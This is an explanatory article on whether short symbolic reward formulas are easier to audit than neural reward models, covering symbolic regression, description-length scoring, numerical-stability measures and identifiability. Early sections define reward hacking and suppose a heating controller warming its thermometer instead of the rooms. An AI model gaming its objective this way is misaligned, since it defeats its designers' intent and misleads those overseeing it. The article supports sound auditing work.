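# Are short symbolic objectives easier to audit than neural ones?

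## What it means to audit an objective

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a function that developers train or run a system to maximise. A heating controller may maximise a mixture of comfort and economy, while a chatbot in training maximises the score that another program gives its answers. The system follows the function rather than the designers' intentions, so an error in the objective becomes an error in behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly on its objective but fails to do what the designers wanted.

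A symbolic objective is an explicit formula, rule set, logical specification or small decision tree over named inputs. A neural objective is the output of a neural network, which computes it through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have no assigned meaning. Many researchers assume that an outsider can check a short formula more easily than a network. How far this is true matters because checking an objective can reveal a fault before the system acts on it.

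### Rewards, values and reward models

Most of the objectives at issue come from reinforcement learning, in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. A reward function scores the state, the action or (for a chatbot) the response. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the expected total of those scores. That total is the return, which Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, write for a policy $\pi$ and a run of $H$ steps as

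$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t)\right].$$

A value function, or value model, estimates the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. A state can have a poor reward but a decent value, as when the house is cold at five in the morning but the boiler is already running.

Suppose the owner of that house writes an objective for the heating controller, scored once an hour:

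$$R = -|T - 20| - 0.5E$$

Here $T$ is the thermometer reading in degrees Celsius and $E$ the energy used that hour in kilowatt-hours. The same objective also exists as a small neural network with three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.5T - 10), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ 80 - 4T), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\ 2E)$$

$$R = -2h_1 - 0.25h_2 - 0.25h_3$$

The two versions give the same score for every temperature and amount of energy. The target of 20 degrees is visible in the formula but appears nowhere among the network's numbers. A reader can recover it by finding where $h_1$ and $h_2$ reach zero, but the networks developers use are too large for anyone to do this by hand. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined two production reward models, each a language model of about 8 billion parameters with a scoring layer in place of the usual vocabulary output.

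A reward model is a reward function that developers learn from human or AI judgements about which behaviour is better. They resort to one when nobody can write the reward down, as with the quality of an essay. The usual recipe, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step, begins with pairs of responses to the same prompt and a judge's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, then links scores to choices. If responses $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that the judge prefers $i$ is

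$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and an auditor can't interpret a score of 7 on its own. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so training also does not determine how scores for different prompts compare.

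### Four questions for an auditor

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. They also insist that the auditor be a third party, because outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that assess themselves. An audit of an objective is much narrower than the company-wide audits they describe. Someone other than the optimiser examines what the objective rewards and whether that is what its designers intended. This requires both evaluation, to characterise the function, and verification, to test a claim about it.

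Four questions cover the work:

1. What does this objective reward?
2. Is that what its designers intended?
3. What will a system that maximises it do?
4. Can another person check the answer?

An auditor can read from the heating formula that it rewards a thermometer reading near 20 and a low energy bill, with one degree worth exactly two kilowatt-hours. The formula doesn't show whether the owner intended that exchange rate. If an elderly parent lives in the house and the temperature must never fall below 16, the formula is wrong, but an auditor couldn't discover this from the formula alone.

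A maximising controller's behaviour also depends on the house. If the house is so draughty that each extra degree takes more than two kilowatt-hours every hour, the best-scoring policy in winter is to leave the heating off. The formula gives that threshold but not how draughty the house is. The score also won't show whether the controller has found a way to warm the thermometer instead of the rooms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that rewards in general go up when the system games them, so developers should log and inspect the behaviour too.

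Anyone with the formula can check the answer by redoing the arithmetic above. Brundage and colleagues ask for audit procedures that are reproducible wherever feasible, and a short formula starts with an obvious advantage on that criterion. The same four questions apply below to every kind of objective, including neural ones.

### The case for symbolic objectives

The proponents' argument is mostly about size. Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small trees of arithmetic and logical operations and used each tree's output as the reward for a learning agent. They argue that such rewards are easier to parse than neural ones and lend themselves to formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a specification) and to removing bias from the resulting policies. If a policy misbehaves, an engineer might trace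 the fault to a few operations. Their printed example uses 22 operations, while the neural method they compared it with uses 5,634 parameters to compute its reward.

Sapora and colleagues make a stronger claim for rewards written as Python code, which they call "inherently interpretable and verifiable". They have a good reason to expect short code to suffice, since a reward is often far simpler to express than the behaviour that maximises it. For example, "Reach the green door" is one line, but walking there takes many decisions. Using legible rewards did not reduce performance very much either. On four simulated-robot tasks, agents that learned from code written by GPT-4o reached between 77% and 97% of the return of agents that learned from the true reward.

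Other researchers have the same hope for different notations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists rewards written as weighted sums, binary trees and finite-state machines (diagrams of stages with rules for moving between them). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a weighted sum of features that people can understand, with the stated benefit that they can see which features are vulnerable to exploitation. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its reward model computes human-readable concepts and then uses them to produce a score, a design presented as a step towards auditable rewards.

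Sheikh and colleagues started this argument, but their own claim is more cautious. They write that they "cannot claim" their example reward is interpretable, only that it is relatively easier to analyse. What would make a reward interpretable?

### Sparsity, transparency and mechanism

Physical scientists have argued for longer over the word "interpretable", because they use algorithms to search for a formula or differential equation that describes their data, a practice called equation discovery. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reviewed how authors in this field use the word and separated three senses. Sparsity means that the expression is compact, with few terms or symbols. Transparency means that an analyst can easily infer its behaviour over a wide range of inputs by looking at it. Mechanism means that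 one knows the physical meaning of the expression, and so why each term is there.

All 16 papers in Rowan and Doostan's table rely on sparsity, eight also on transparency, and two on mechanism. Most of the papers never define interpretability, so Rowan and Doostan had to infer much of this from context. Makke and Chawla (2023) do define it in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, where they call learnable models interpretable "if expressed as mathematical equations". Their example is the force between two electric charges. They count a plain weighted sum of the charges and the distance as interpretable, although physics all but rules it out. A neural network would fit the data well but count as uninterpretable. Coulomb's law, $F = kq_1q_2/r^2$, is interpretable and fits the data, but the weighted sum shows that a formula can be readable and still wrong.

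Rowan and Doostan's complaint is that sparsity does not deliver understanding either. They imagine an experiment on a beam, fixed at one end, in which an algorithm finds that the displacement $u$ depends on the applied force $F$ as

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2.$$

An engineer recognises an elastic response in the first term and a stiffening effect in the second only because engineers already know about both. If $F$ were instead hours of study and $u$ a test result relative to the average, nobody could say what the two terms of the same formula represent.

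Rowan and Doostan's second case compares two discovered expressions. The first is an equation for a substance carried along in a fluid. It has recognisable terms for flow, diffusion and reaction, plus a short term, $\lambda_4\left|\partial c/\partial x\right|c$, that no one can explain. The second is a complicated combination of logarithms and exponentials for the energy stored in a deformed material. They call the second more interpretable because every specialist knows what stored energy is, and they would say the same if it were an ordinary neural network. Their historical example is Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were compact and accurate but, by their account, not interpretable until Newton derived them some 70 years later.

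They therefore call a learned model interpretable when scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or when it represents an empirical component of a model derived that way. Sparsity is not part of their definition. They grant only that scientists are more likely to eventually derive a short equation than a network.

Less of this carries over to an auditor than it first seems. Rowan and Doostan expressly set aside safety, trust and debugging as matters for those who apply science, and that group includes auditors. The beam formula makes the absurd prediction that beyond $F = \lambda_1/2\lambda_2$ a harder push bends the beam less. They grant that an analyst who notices this might prevent a problem that a black-box model would have caused, and noticing such problems is an auditor's job. The peak is still visible when the formula is relabelled to describe study hours, though only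 someone who knows about students can judge whether it reflects exhaustion or is an artefact. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, make a similar point with Newton's law of gravity, since a user can tell from its form alone to avoid distances near zero.

A defender of sparsity should object most strongly to the stored-energy example, because knowing what a function is for is different from knowing which inputs it scores highly. A neural reward model would nearly pass Rowan and Doostan's standard, since everyone knows it is meant to estimate what people prefer, but an auditor would still need to know which inputs it scores highly. Gambhir and colleagues make a more useful distinction between "interpretability", which is understanding a model's structure, and "explainability", which is connecting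 that structure to knowledge of the field. They hold that explainability requires at least some interpretability first, and that interpretability without explainability is common. For example, astronomers describe the density of dark matter halos with simple formulas whose parameters they understand, but they cannot say why the formulas have that shape.

An important part of the argument still applies to reward functions, though. A reward function has no physics from which to derive a term. The nearest equivalent of a mechanism is the designer's reason for including the term, which an auditor needs to judge whether the objective matches its designers' intentions. The auditor can ask a person who wrote the formula, but if a search algorithm wrote it, there may be no reason except that the term improved the score. As with the stray term in the fluid equation, anyone can then compute the unexplained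 term, but no one can say whether it belongs. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) supports Rowan and Doostan to this extent, holding that explanations work only within a theoretical framework that the reader already finds intelligible.

The 22-operation reward of Sheikh and colleagues makes a good test, because they printed it in full. It comes from PixelCopter, a small game in which a helicopter must avoid the floor, the ceiling and oncoming blocks. They remark that it "appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables", and cosines and a tangent of positions are indeed there. But follow the code to its last line. Write $a$ for the number that codes the agent's action. The reward is the smaller of $a/10$ and a switch $z$, which is 1 when two intermediate quantities are equal and 0 otherwise. One of those quantities is minus an absolute value, so it never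 exceeds zero. The other is either at least 0.1 or equal to $a^2$, so it never falls below zero. They can be equal only when both are zero, which requires $a = 0$, and then the smaller of $a/10$ and $z$ is zero anyway. In every other case $z$ is 0. The whole tree therefore reduces to

$$R = \min(a/10,\ 0).$$

The trigonometry has no effect, and this reward depends only on the action, not on the floor, the ceiling or the blocks. An agent maximising it would avoid any action with a negative code. If no action has a negative code, every way of flying earns zero. Sheikh and colleagues do not give the codes, so we cannot tell from the formula which is the case.

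This example supports both sides. A few lines of algebra, which any reader can check, gave a complete account of what the function rewards. No one could hope for that from 5,634 unlabelled parameters. But the expression wasn't transparent, even though it was sparse from the start, and the researchers who published it had the wrong impression of what it depended on.

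## How a short formula is found and chosen

An algorithm, not a person, put the cosines in the PixelCopter reward. It assembled the formula, tested it and kept it because it scored well. An auditor of such a formula needs to know how the search worked, because the search settings limit what the formula could have contained. The best-documented searches come from equation discovery, and they mostly use genetic programming, exhaustive enumeration or sparse regression over a library of candidate terms.

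Researchers usually measure a formula's complexity by drawing it as a tree and counting the nodes, one for each variable, constant and operation. The heating formula, $-|T-20|-0.5E$, has nine nodes: $T$, 20, the subtraction between them, the absolute value, the minus sign in front, 0.5, $E$, their multiplication, and the subtraction that joins the two halves.

The number of possible trees grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The longest formula in a standard benchmark of physics equations has 40 nodes. Even with the shape of its tree fixed, *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) gives about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ ways to label it. No algorithm can try them all, so someone has to narrow the set of candidates beforehand.

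### Sparse regression over a library

The narrowest search is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), which looks for an equation describing how a system changes over time. The user supplies measurements and a library of candidate terms. Suppose an engineer has logged the indoor temperature $T$, the outdoor temperature $T_o$ and the heater's energy use $E$ every minute, and wants an equation for the rate at which the house warms. The library might contain $1, T, T_o, E, T^2$ and $TE$. The algorithm then:

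1. estimates the rate of change of $T$ at each moment from the log;
2. finds the weighted sum of library terms that best matches those rates;
3. sets the smallest weights to zero and refits the others, repeating until the list stops shrinking.

If all goes well, the result is a formula like $dT/dt = -0.1T + 0.1T_o + 0.8E$, which an engineer can immediately read as heat leaking out and heat going in.

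The method is fast because it uses only the terms in its library, but this is also its main weakness. If the engineer leaves $T_o$ out of the library, the algorithm still returns an equation, with the remaining terms fitted to compensate for the missing one. *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (2026) describes SINDy as effective for structured systems but sensitive to noise and to the choice of library.

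A comparison in *Symbolic Foundation Regressor on Complex Networks* (2025) shows how much the output can depend on the search. On one dataset with two inputs, SINDy returned

$$y = 2.137x_0^2 + 10.329x_0x_1 + 1.285x_0 - 1.071x_1^2 + 3.8x_1 - 0.112,$$

while PySR, a popular genetic-programming tool, returned $y = x_0x_1(x_0 + 8.921)$. SINDy's answer has every term that a quadratic in two variables can have, so the sparse step removed nothing. PySR's answer multiplies out to $x_0^2x_1 + 8.921x_0x_1$, and its cubic term was out of SINDy's reach if the library stopped at squares, as it seems to have done. If the polynomial were a reward, an auditor might spend a long time wondering why anyone would penalise $x_1^2$. The answer could simply be that the library lacked a better term.

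### Genetic programming

Genetic programming builds its own terms, using data and a list of permitted operations supplied by the user. The method is modeled on natural selection. As Desmond (2025) describes it in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, the algorithm creates a population of mostly random formulas, measures how well each fits the data and discards the worst. It then makes the next generation by mutation, which changes one part of a formula, and by crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas. For instance, crossing $|T-20|$ with $0.5E$ could yield $0.5|T-20|$. The cycle repeats until a formula is accurate enough or time runs out.

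The user's choices include the operations, the largest permitted size, the stopping rule and how to weigh accuracy against brevity. These choices are less visible than a library but just as important. *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical fitness function, which multiplies a formula's accuracy score by 0.999 for every symbol. Going from 10 symbols to 20 lowers the score by only about 1%, which a slightly better fit can easily offset.

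With such a mild penalty, formulas tend to accumulate unnecessary parts. Aldeia's doctoral thesis, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), lists two common kinds. Bloat is growth in size without a justified gain in accuracy. Introns are parts of a formula that have no effect on its output. The trigonometric part of the PixelCopter reward is an intron by this definition, and Sheikh and colleagues had evolved that reward in much this way. An auditor should expect introns in any evolved formula and should simplify it before interpreting it.

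Newer systems speed up the search with neural networks. According to *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), some networks learn from large collections of formulas to write plausible candidates directly, and language models can revise candidates or suggest new building blocks for genetic programming. People must also choose the training formulas before the search begins.

All of these searches can miss a good formula, because they return only the best candidate they tried. Nobody knows how often they miss one.

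### Exhaustive search

Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, removed that uncertainty by trying every formula within limits the user sets. The user chooses only the set of operations and the maximum number of nodes. The algorithm first lists every tree shape. With four nodes, for example, there are 81 ways to arrange nodes that take zero, one or two inputs, but only four of them form a complete tree. It then fills each shape with every permitted combination of symbols, removes duplicates such as $\theta + x$ and $x + \theta$, fits the constants in the remaining formulas, and ranks the results.

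Removing duplicates makes the search feasible. With eight symbols (the variable, a free constant, the reciprocal, the four arithmetic operations and powers) and at most ten nodes, a naive count gives about 168 million formulas. Only 5.2 million of these are valid, and 134,234 of those are distinct.

This thoroughness limits the search to very short formulas. Desmond says a typical run reaches ten nodes and takes about 200 processor-hours, and expects that far more computing power would add at most about one node. A planned rewrite with better algorithms should reach about 13 nodes. The 2022 version also handles only one input variable, so it couldn't have found the heating formula, which has nine nodes but two inputs.

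The guarantee is useful within those limits. Desmond reports a test in which algorithms had to identify a function from 100,000 noiseless points. Exhaustive search found the standard bell curve as a seven-node formula, $y = \theta_1\theta_0^{x^2}$, with constants that match $1/\sqrt{e}$ and $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Of five other programs, only Operon found the curve, and its formula needed 11 nodes. PySR did not find it, although Bartlett and colleagues ran it for ten hours on 24 processor cores.

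Desmond concludes that most algorithms "fail even on very simple problems". One benchmark is weak support for such a broad claim, especially when the developers of the winning method ran it and it suits their method well. But the contest shows that a respected program can return a decent approximation and fail to find a short, exact formula. An auditor shouldn't assume that an evolved objective is the simplest one that would have worked.

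### The trade-off between error and size

Longer formulas can nearly always fit the data better. A polynomial with enough terms passes through every data point, noise included, and then predicts new points badly. Most searches therefore return a set of formulas rather than one. They keep the most accurate formula found at each size, unless a shorter one does at least as well. On a plot of error against size, the remaining formulas form a curve called the Pareto front, along which the error can be reduced only by accepting a longer formula.

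Someone still has to pick a point on the curve. The usual mathematical statement of the problem, which *NestyNet. III* gives in a more general form, puts a price $\lambda$ on complexity $C$ and looks for the formula $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2 + \lambda\, C(f).$$

The higher the penalty on length, the shorter the chosen formula, and the data don't determine how high the penalty should be. Desmond lists other ways to choose a formula, such as judging by eye, deciding on a size in advance or stopping where the error on held-back data starts to rise. In his view, none has a rigorous justification, though the choice of method "may radically alter the outcome".

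PySR can automate the choice by finding the bend in the curve, where adding a node has just produced the largest proportional drop in error. This would have worked on the bell-curve data if PySR had found the right formula, because the error collapses at seven nodes. The bend is often a less reliable guide on real data. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, warn against the automatic choice because formulas well past the bend fit a galaxy dataset markedly better. Choosing by hand is also difficult, since the user may have hundreds of expressions to explore, as *rEGGression* (2025) points out.

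The curve also depends on how researchers measure size. Some count nodes, others measure the depth of the tree, and others give extra weight to operations they consider hard to understand. Aldeia finds no consensus on which measure to use. A formula can be on the curve under one measure and off it under another, so "the simplest accurate formula" has no fixed meaning unless the measure is specified.

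### Scoring by description length

Bartlett and colleagues wanted to avoid setting a price by hand. They measured error and complexity in the same unit, information, using an older idea called minimum description length. Imagine sending a dataset to a colleague. One could send every number, or one could send a formula plus the corrections needed to recover the data from its predictions. A good formula makes the whole message short. Leaving out a small term for whole-number constants, the length is

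$$L = -\log \hat{\mathcal{L}} \;+\; k\log n \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{p} \log\frac{2|\theta_i|}{\Delta_i}.$$

The first term is the code length of the corrections. $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the probability of the data under the formula with its best-fitting constants, so a poor fit makes this term large. The second term is the code length of the structure, for a tree with $k$ nodes and $n$ distinct symbols. The third is the code length of the $p$ fitted constants. The method rounds each constant $\theta_i$ to some step $\Delta_i$ before sending it, choosing the step that best balances a shorter number against a worse fit. The factor of 2 accounts for the sign. All logarithms are natural, so the lengths are in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

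Bartlett and colleagues tried the score on 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. The formulas predict the square of the expansion rate from $x$, a quantity that is 1 today and larger in the past. Two of the candidates compare as follows, in nats:

| | $\theta_0x^2$ | $\theta_0 + \theta_1x^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Structure | 5.49 | 12.48 |
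| Constants | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 |

A reader can check the structure row by hand. With no symbol for squaring, $\theta_0x^2$ becomes $\theta_0 \times x \times x$, which has five nodes and three distinct symbols, giving $5\log 3 = 5.49$. The formula $\theta_0 + \theta_1x^3$ has nine nodes and four distinct symbols, giving $9\log 4 = 12.48$. In the constants row, the shorter formula's 2.53 nats correspond to a rounding step of about 620 for $\theta_0$, so the data do not support anything like the six digits in its best-fitting value of 3883.44.

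The longer formula fits better by about 1 nat, but its extra structure and second constant take about 8 nats to encode. The shorter one therefore scores better by 7.12 nats, which Desmond converts to odds of 1,240 to 1. The longer formula is the standard equation of modern cosmology, but Bartlett and colleagues do not conclude that cosmologists are mistaken. The code length of the corrections grows in proportion to the amount of data while that of the structure stays fixed, and they estimate that about a thousand measurements of the same quality would put the standard equation first. A good score therefore means that a formula summarizes the data so far compactly, which does not establish that it is correct.

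Description length works well as a practical filter. In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) took seven known functions, generated 100 noisy points from each, and produced 100 distorted versions of each function that fitted those points better than the original did. They ranked the candidates by several criteria. Choosing by fit alone gave the worst predictions on new data in nearly every case. Description length gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error on six of the seven functions, and its top choices were the shortest. No criterion was best in every case, and the test was made easier by always including the true function among the candidates.

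The score does not remove the user's influence entirely. Desmond notes that $\tan x$ takes fewer nats to encode than the equivalent $\sin x/\cos x$. By the formula above, the lengths are $2\log 2 = 1.39$ and $5\log 4 = 6.93$ nats, so the user's decision whether to include tangent as an operator changes this function's score by more than 5 nats.

### Same size, different structure

Counting symbols also ignores how they fit together. Desmond gives the example of $\sin(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$ and $\sin(\sin(x_1+x_2))$, which contain the same symbols and so have the same structural cost. Physicists meet sums of sines all the time and nested sines almost never. In a search for the energy function behind the universe's earliest expansion, with only three measured numbers as data, the winner was

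$$\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\phi)))).$$

The formula has just six nodes, and Desmond doubts that any sensible theory would produce it. When he replaced the structural penalty with one learned from a catalogue of published theories, the top-ranked formula became the more ordinary $\theta_0\phi^{\theta_1/\phi}$. Doing the same for rewards would require a catalogue of sound reward formulas.

Yu and colleagues tried to measure the problem without a catalogue. They begin with two formulas that both have 20 symbols and fit the same data almost equally well. Their $R^2$ values, the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, are 0.984 and 0.980. The formula with the lower value is a plain sum:

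$$9.3 + 0.37e^{0.98x} + 0.63x - x^2 + 5\cos x.$$

The other formula contains $\sin(\sin(\cot(-290x)))$. A cotangent runs through its whole range, from plus to minus infinity, every time its argument changes by $\pi$, which here happens whenever $x$ changes by about 0.011. No one can tell by reading the formula what it does between two data points, but anyone choosing by size and fit would still pick it.

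The Effective Information Criterion (EIC) is a measure based on rounding errors. For example, the expressions $x$ and $10000x - 9999x$ are equal, but suppose a calculator keeps four significant digits and $x = 1.234$. Then $10000x$ is 12,340, and $9999x$ is 12,338.766, which the calculator also rounds to 12,340. The difference comes out as zero instead of 1.234, so the longer expression loses all four significant digits.

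To compute the EIC, one supposes that every node adds a small random relative error and follows the errors up the tree. If $s_k$ is the factor by which the accumulated error at node $k$ exceeds the error added at a single node, then

$$s_k^2 = 1 + \sum_{i} \kappa_{k,i}^2\, s_i^2,$$

where the sum runs over the node's inputs and $\kappa_{k,i}$ is the percentage change in the node's output when input $i$ changes by 1%. For the final subtraction in $10000x - 9999x$ the two values of $\kappa$ are about 10,000 in size, which is where the damage comes from. Yu and colleagues average $s_k^2$ over the data, take the square root, and report the base-10 logarithm at the worst node. The result is roughly the number of significant digits lost.

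They ran 17 search methods ten times each on 133 problems with known answers, 119 from physics textbooks and 14 from the study of dynamical systems. For the comparison of structure they left out formulas with an $R^2$ below 0.8 on test data. The textbook formulas lose 0.85 digits on average. Most discovered formulas lose more, and length is a poor guide to how many, as a selection of the noise-free results shows:

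| Method | Average length | EIC | Problems with $R^2$ above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 9 | 2.1 | 68% |
| DSR | 15 | 1.3 | 34% |
| Operon | 69 | 3.2 | 94% |
| AI Feynman 2 | 113 | 1.2 | 85% |
| SBP-GP | 513 | 7.9 | 94% |

PySR's formulas are by far the shortest here, but they lose more digits than AI Feynman 2's, which are about twelve times as long. Yu and colleagues attribute AI Feynman 2's smaller loss to its strategy of splitting a problem into physically meaningful parts. DSR scores well on the EIC because its developers banned nested trigonometric functions, but it fits far fewer problems.

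Adding the EIC to the fitness function in genetic programming helped only modestly. On the same problems, the average EIC fell from 2.4 to 2.1, and the share of accurate fits rose from 72% to 73%, a change well within the margin of error.

The EIC can also make a sound objective look unstable. In the heating formula, the subtraction $T - 20$ takes the difference of two nearly equal numbers, so it loses about 1.5 digits when the house is at 21 degrees and about 2.5 at 20.1. A working controller keeps the house in that range, so the EIC would rate the formula as less stable than a typical textbook law. The lost digits are harmless because the penalty there is close to zero, and the formula is very easy to read. Many rewards measure distance from a target in this way. A high EIC is a good reason to look for nested or cancelling terms, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

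### Which formulas people prefer

Yu and colleagues also checked their measure against the judgement of 108 volunteers, whom they call experts, with at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Each volunteer saw ten pairs of formulas, with a plot and a description of the data, and chose the more interpretable formula in each pair without seeing the EIC values. The formulas in a pair differed by at most two symbols in length and 0.02 in $R^2$, but by at least 2 in EIC. The volunteers chose the formula with the lower EIC in 69.8% of valid answers, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement between volunteers was only fair, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

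The result supports the claim that readers care about something that size and accuracy don't capture. It is much weaker evidence about auditing, because the volunteers never had to use a formula. They did not predict an output, say which input mattered most or look for a planted mistake. A person can prefer the tidier of two formulas and still misread both. The plots may also have swayed the volunteers, since a wildly oscillating curve looks wrong before one reads the formula. The researchers also picked pairs with the largest gaps in EIC they could find, so the 70% applies to stark contrasts between formulas of one or two variables.

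The study also doesn't show how long a formula can get before people can't read it, because the two formulas in each pair were about equally long. Aldeia notes that researchers often use size as a proxy for interpretability, and by that standard some of the most accurate recent searches do badly. *MorphingNet* (2026) reaches an $R^2$ above 0.999 on 97% of a standard set of problems, but its median formula has 59 operations and 216 constants before a further step that looks for simpler structure. Exhaustive search only reaches formulas of about ten nodes, so for longer ones an auditor has to rely on searches that may have missed a better formula.

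## When several formulas fit the same data

Even an exhaustive search can find several formulas that fit the data equally well. The choice among them then depends on length or chance, and the terms of the reported formula may have little to do with whatever produced the data. Researchers call a formula identifiable when the available data are enough to distinguish it from the other candidates. In the standard example of a formula that is not identifiable, the data are perfect but cover only one wave.

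### One wave, two laws

The Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation describes waves in shallow water. Write $u$ for the height of the surface, $u_t$ for how fast the height changes over time, $u_x$ for the slope along the channel and $u_{xxx}$ for the third derivative along it. Then

$$u_t = -6uu_x - u_{xxx}.$$

One solution is a single hump that moves to the right at speed $c$ without changing shape:

$$u = \frac{c}{2}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{c}}{2}(x - ct)\right).$$

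The function $\mathrm{sech}^2$ is a smooth bump with a peak of 1, so this hump is $c/2$ high. But anything that slides along at speed $c$ without changing shape also obeys a much simpler law, the one-way wave equation:

$$u_t = -c\,u_x.$$

Both laws fit perfect measurements of the hump, and so does any weighted average of the two. Their predictions differ for other waves. Under the KdV equation, a hump twice as high travels twice as fast, while under the one-way equation, every hump travels at $c$.

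Preferring the shorter formula makes the problem worse here. *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016) points out that sparse regression would pick the one-way equation because it has fewer terms. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) reports that this happened with noiseless records of single waves with speeds of 5 and 1. The search returned the one-way equation for both waves, with a different $c$ for each.

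Recording waves of different heights solves this problem. *Discovering PDEs from Multiple Experiments* (2021) used one dataset with a single wave and another with two, both with 10% noise, and required the search to use the same terms for both. The search returned $u_t = -0.083u_x - 5.9uu_x - 0.99u_{xxx}$, which is close to the KdV equation but includes a small, incorrect $u_x$ term.

### When the data single out one equation

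*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) turned the wave example into a general test. If two different equations fit the same data, their difference is an expression that equals zero at every observation. For the single wave, that expression is $c\,u_x - 6uu_x - u_{xxx}$. Conversely, adding any multiple of such an expression to a correct equation gives another equation that fits the data. An equation is therefore unique exactly when no candidate expression, other than zero itself, equals zero at every observation.

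Whether the data can single out one formula depends on which equations the search allows. If it allows only weighted sums of some listed quantities, no listed quantity may be a weighted sum of the others in the data. If it allows polynomials, no polynomial relation may connect the quantities. If it allows every continuous function, the data must come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values, which no real dataset does. Allowing more operations therefore makes the search more likely to include the true formula, but more varied data is needed to identify it.

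Suppose a thermostat held the house at exactly 20 degrees throughout the heating log. Then $T - 20$ is always zero, so the engineer can add any multiple of it to the equation without changing the fit. Worse, $dT/dt = 0$ also fits perfectly, because the temperature never changed, and it is about as short as an equation can be.

Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, deliberately produced data that several formulas could fit. They took a three-variable model of the atmosphere and varied one setting so that the same equations produced a steady state, a repeating cycle or chaos. Neither SINDy nor PySR could recover the equations from the steady state, even with 10,000 noiseless observations. Restricting the candidates to the true terms didn't help.

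Their result for a small repeating cycle should worry an auditor more. They removed every true term from SINDy's library, and on two of five trajectories the resulting equation still predicted held-out data with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Held-out data are a weak safeguard when they come from the same narrow range as the training data. Gallo and colleagues give the example of a body on a circular orbit, where gravity and a spring can exert the same pull. At twice the distance, gravity would be a quarter as strong and the spring's pull would be twice as strong.

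They measure how far two formulas $f$ and $g$ differ on the $N$ states that the data include:

$$D(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(f(x_n) - g(x_n)\right)^2.$$

When $D$ is small, the number of observations needed to tell the formulas apart grows in proportion to $1/D$. If $D$ is zero for every state the system visits, no number of observations is enough. Before any search, an analyst can also check how close some combination of the candidate terms comes to cancelling out on the data, though Gallo and colleagues haven't tested this check as a predictor on its own.

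Prior knowledge that shrinks the list of candidate terms can make up for less varied data. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, proved that a system with a conserved quantity is never uniquely discoverable among all analytic functions, a very broad class of smooth functions. A frictionless pendulum, for example, keeps its energy $E$ at the starting value $E_0$. Because $E - E_0$ is zero along the pendulum's whole path, one can multiply it by any analytic function and add the result to the equation, and the new equation will fit the same data. Chaotic systems often escape this problem because they visit many different states. Gallo and colleagues found that a large regular cycle worked about as well as chaos when they were choosing from a short list of terms.

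Knowing that a system is sparse does not always help to identify it. One trajectory is enough to identify almost all linear systems, but *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) shows that this stops being true when many of the coefficients are zero.

The best positive result is in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, where Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) proved that their method recovers the true law in the limit of complete, noiseless measurements, if the method can express that law and an identifiability condition holds. Auditors rarely have complete measurements, and data from people's judgements are always noisy.

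### How much noise is too much

Noise makes uniqueness harder to check. With exact data, an analyst can put the values of the candidate terms in a table and compute its singular values, which measure how much the table varies in each independent direction. If the smallest is zero, some combination of terms cancels out and the equation is not unique. With noisy data, the smallest singular value is slightly positive even when the equation is not unique.

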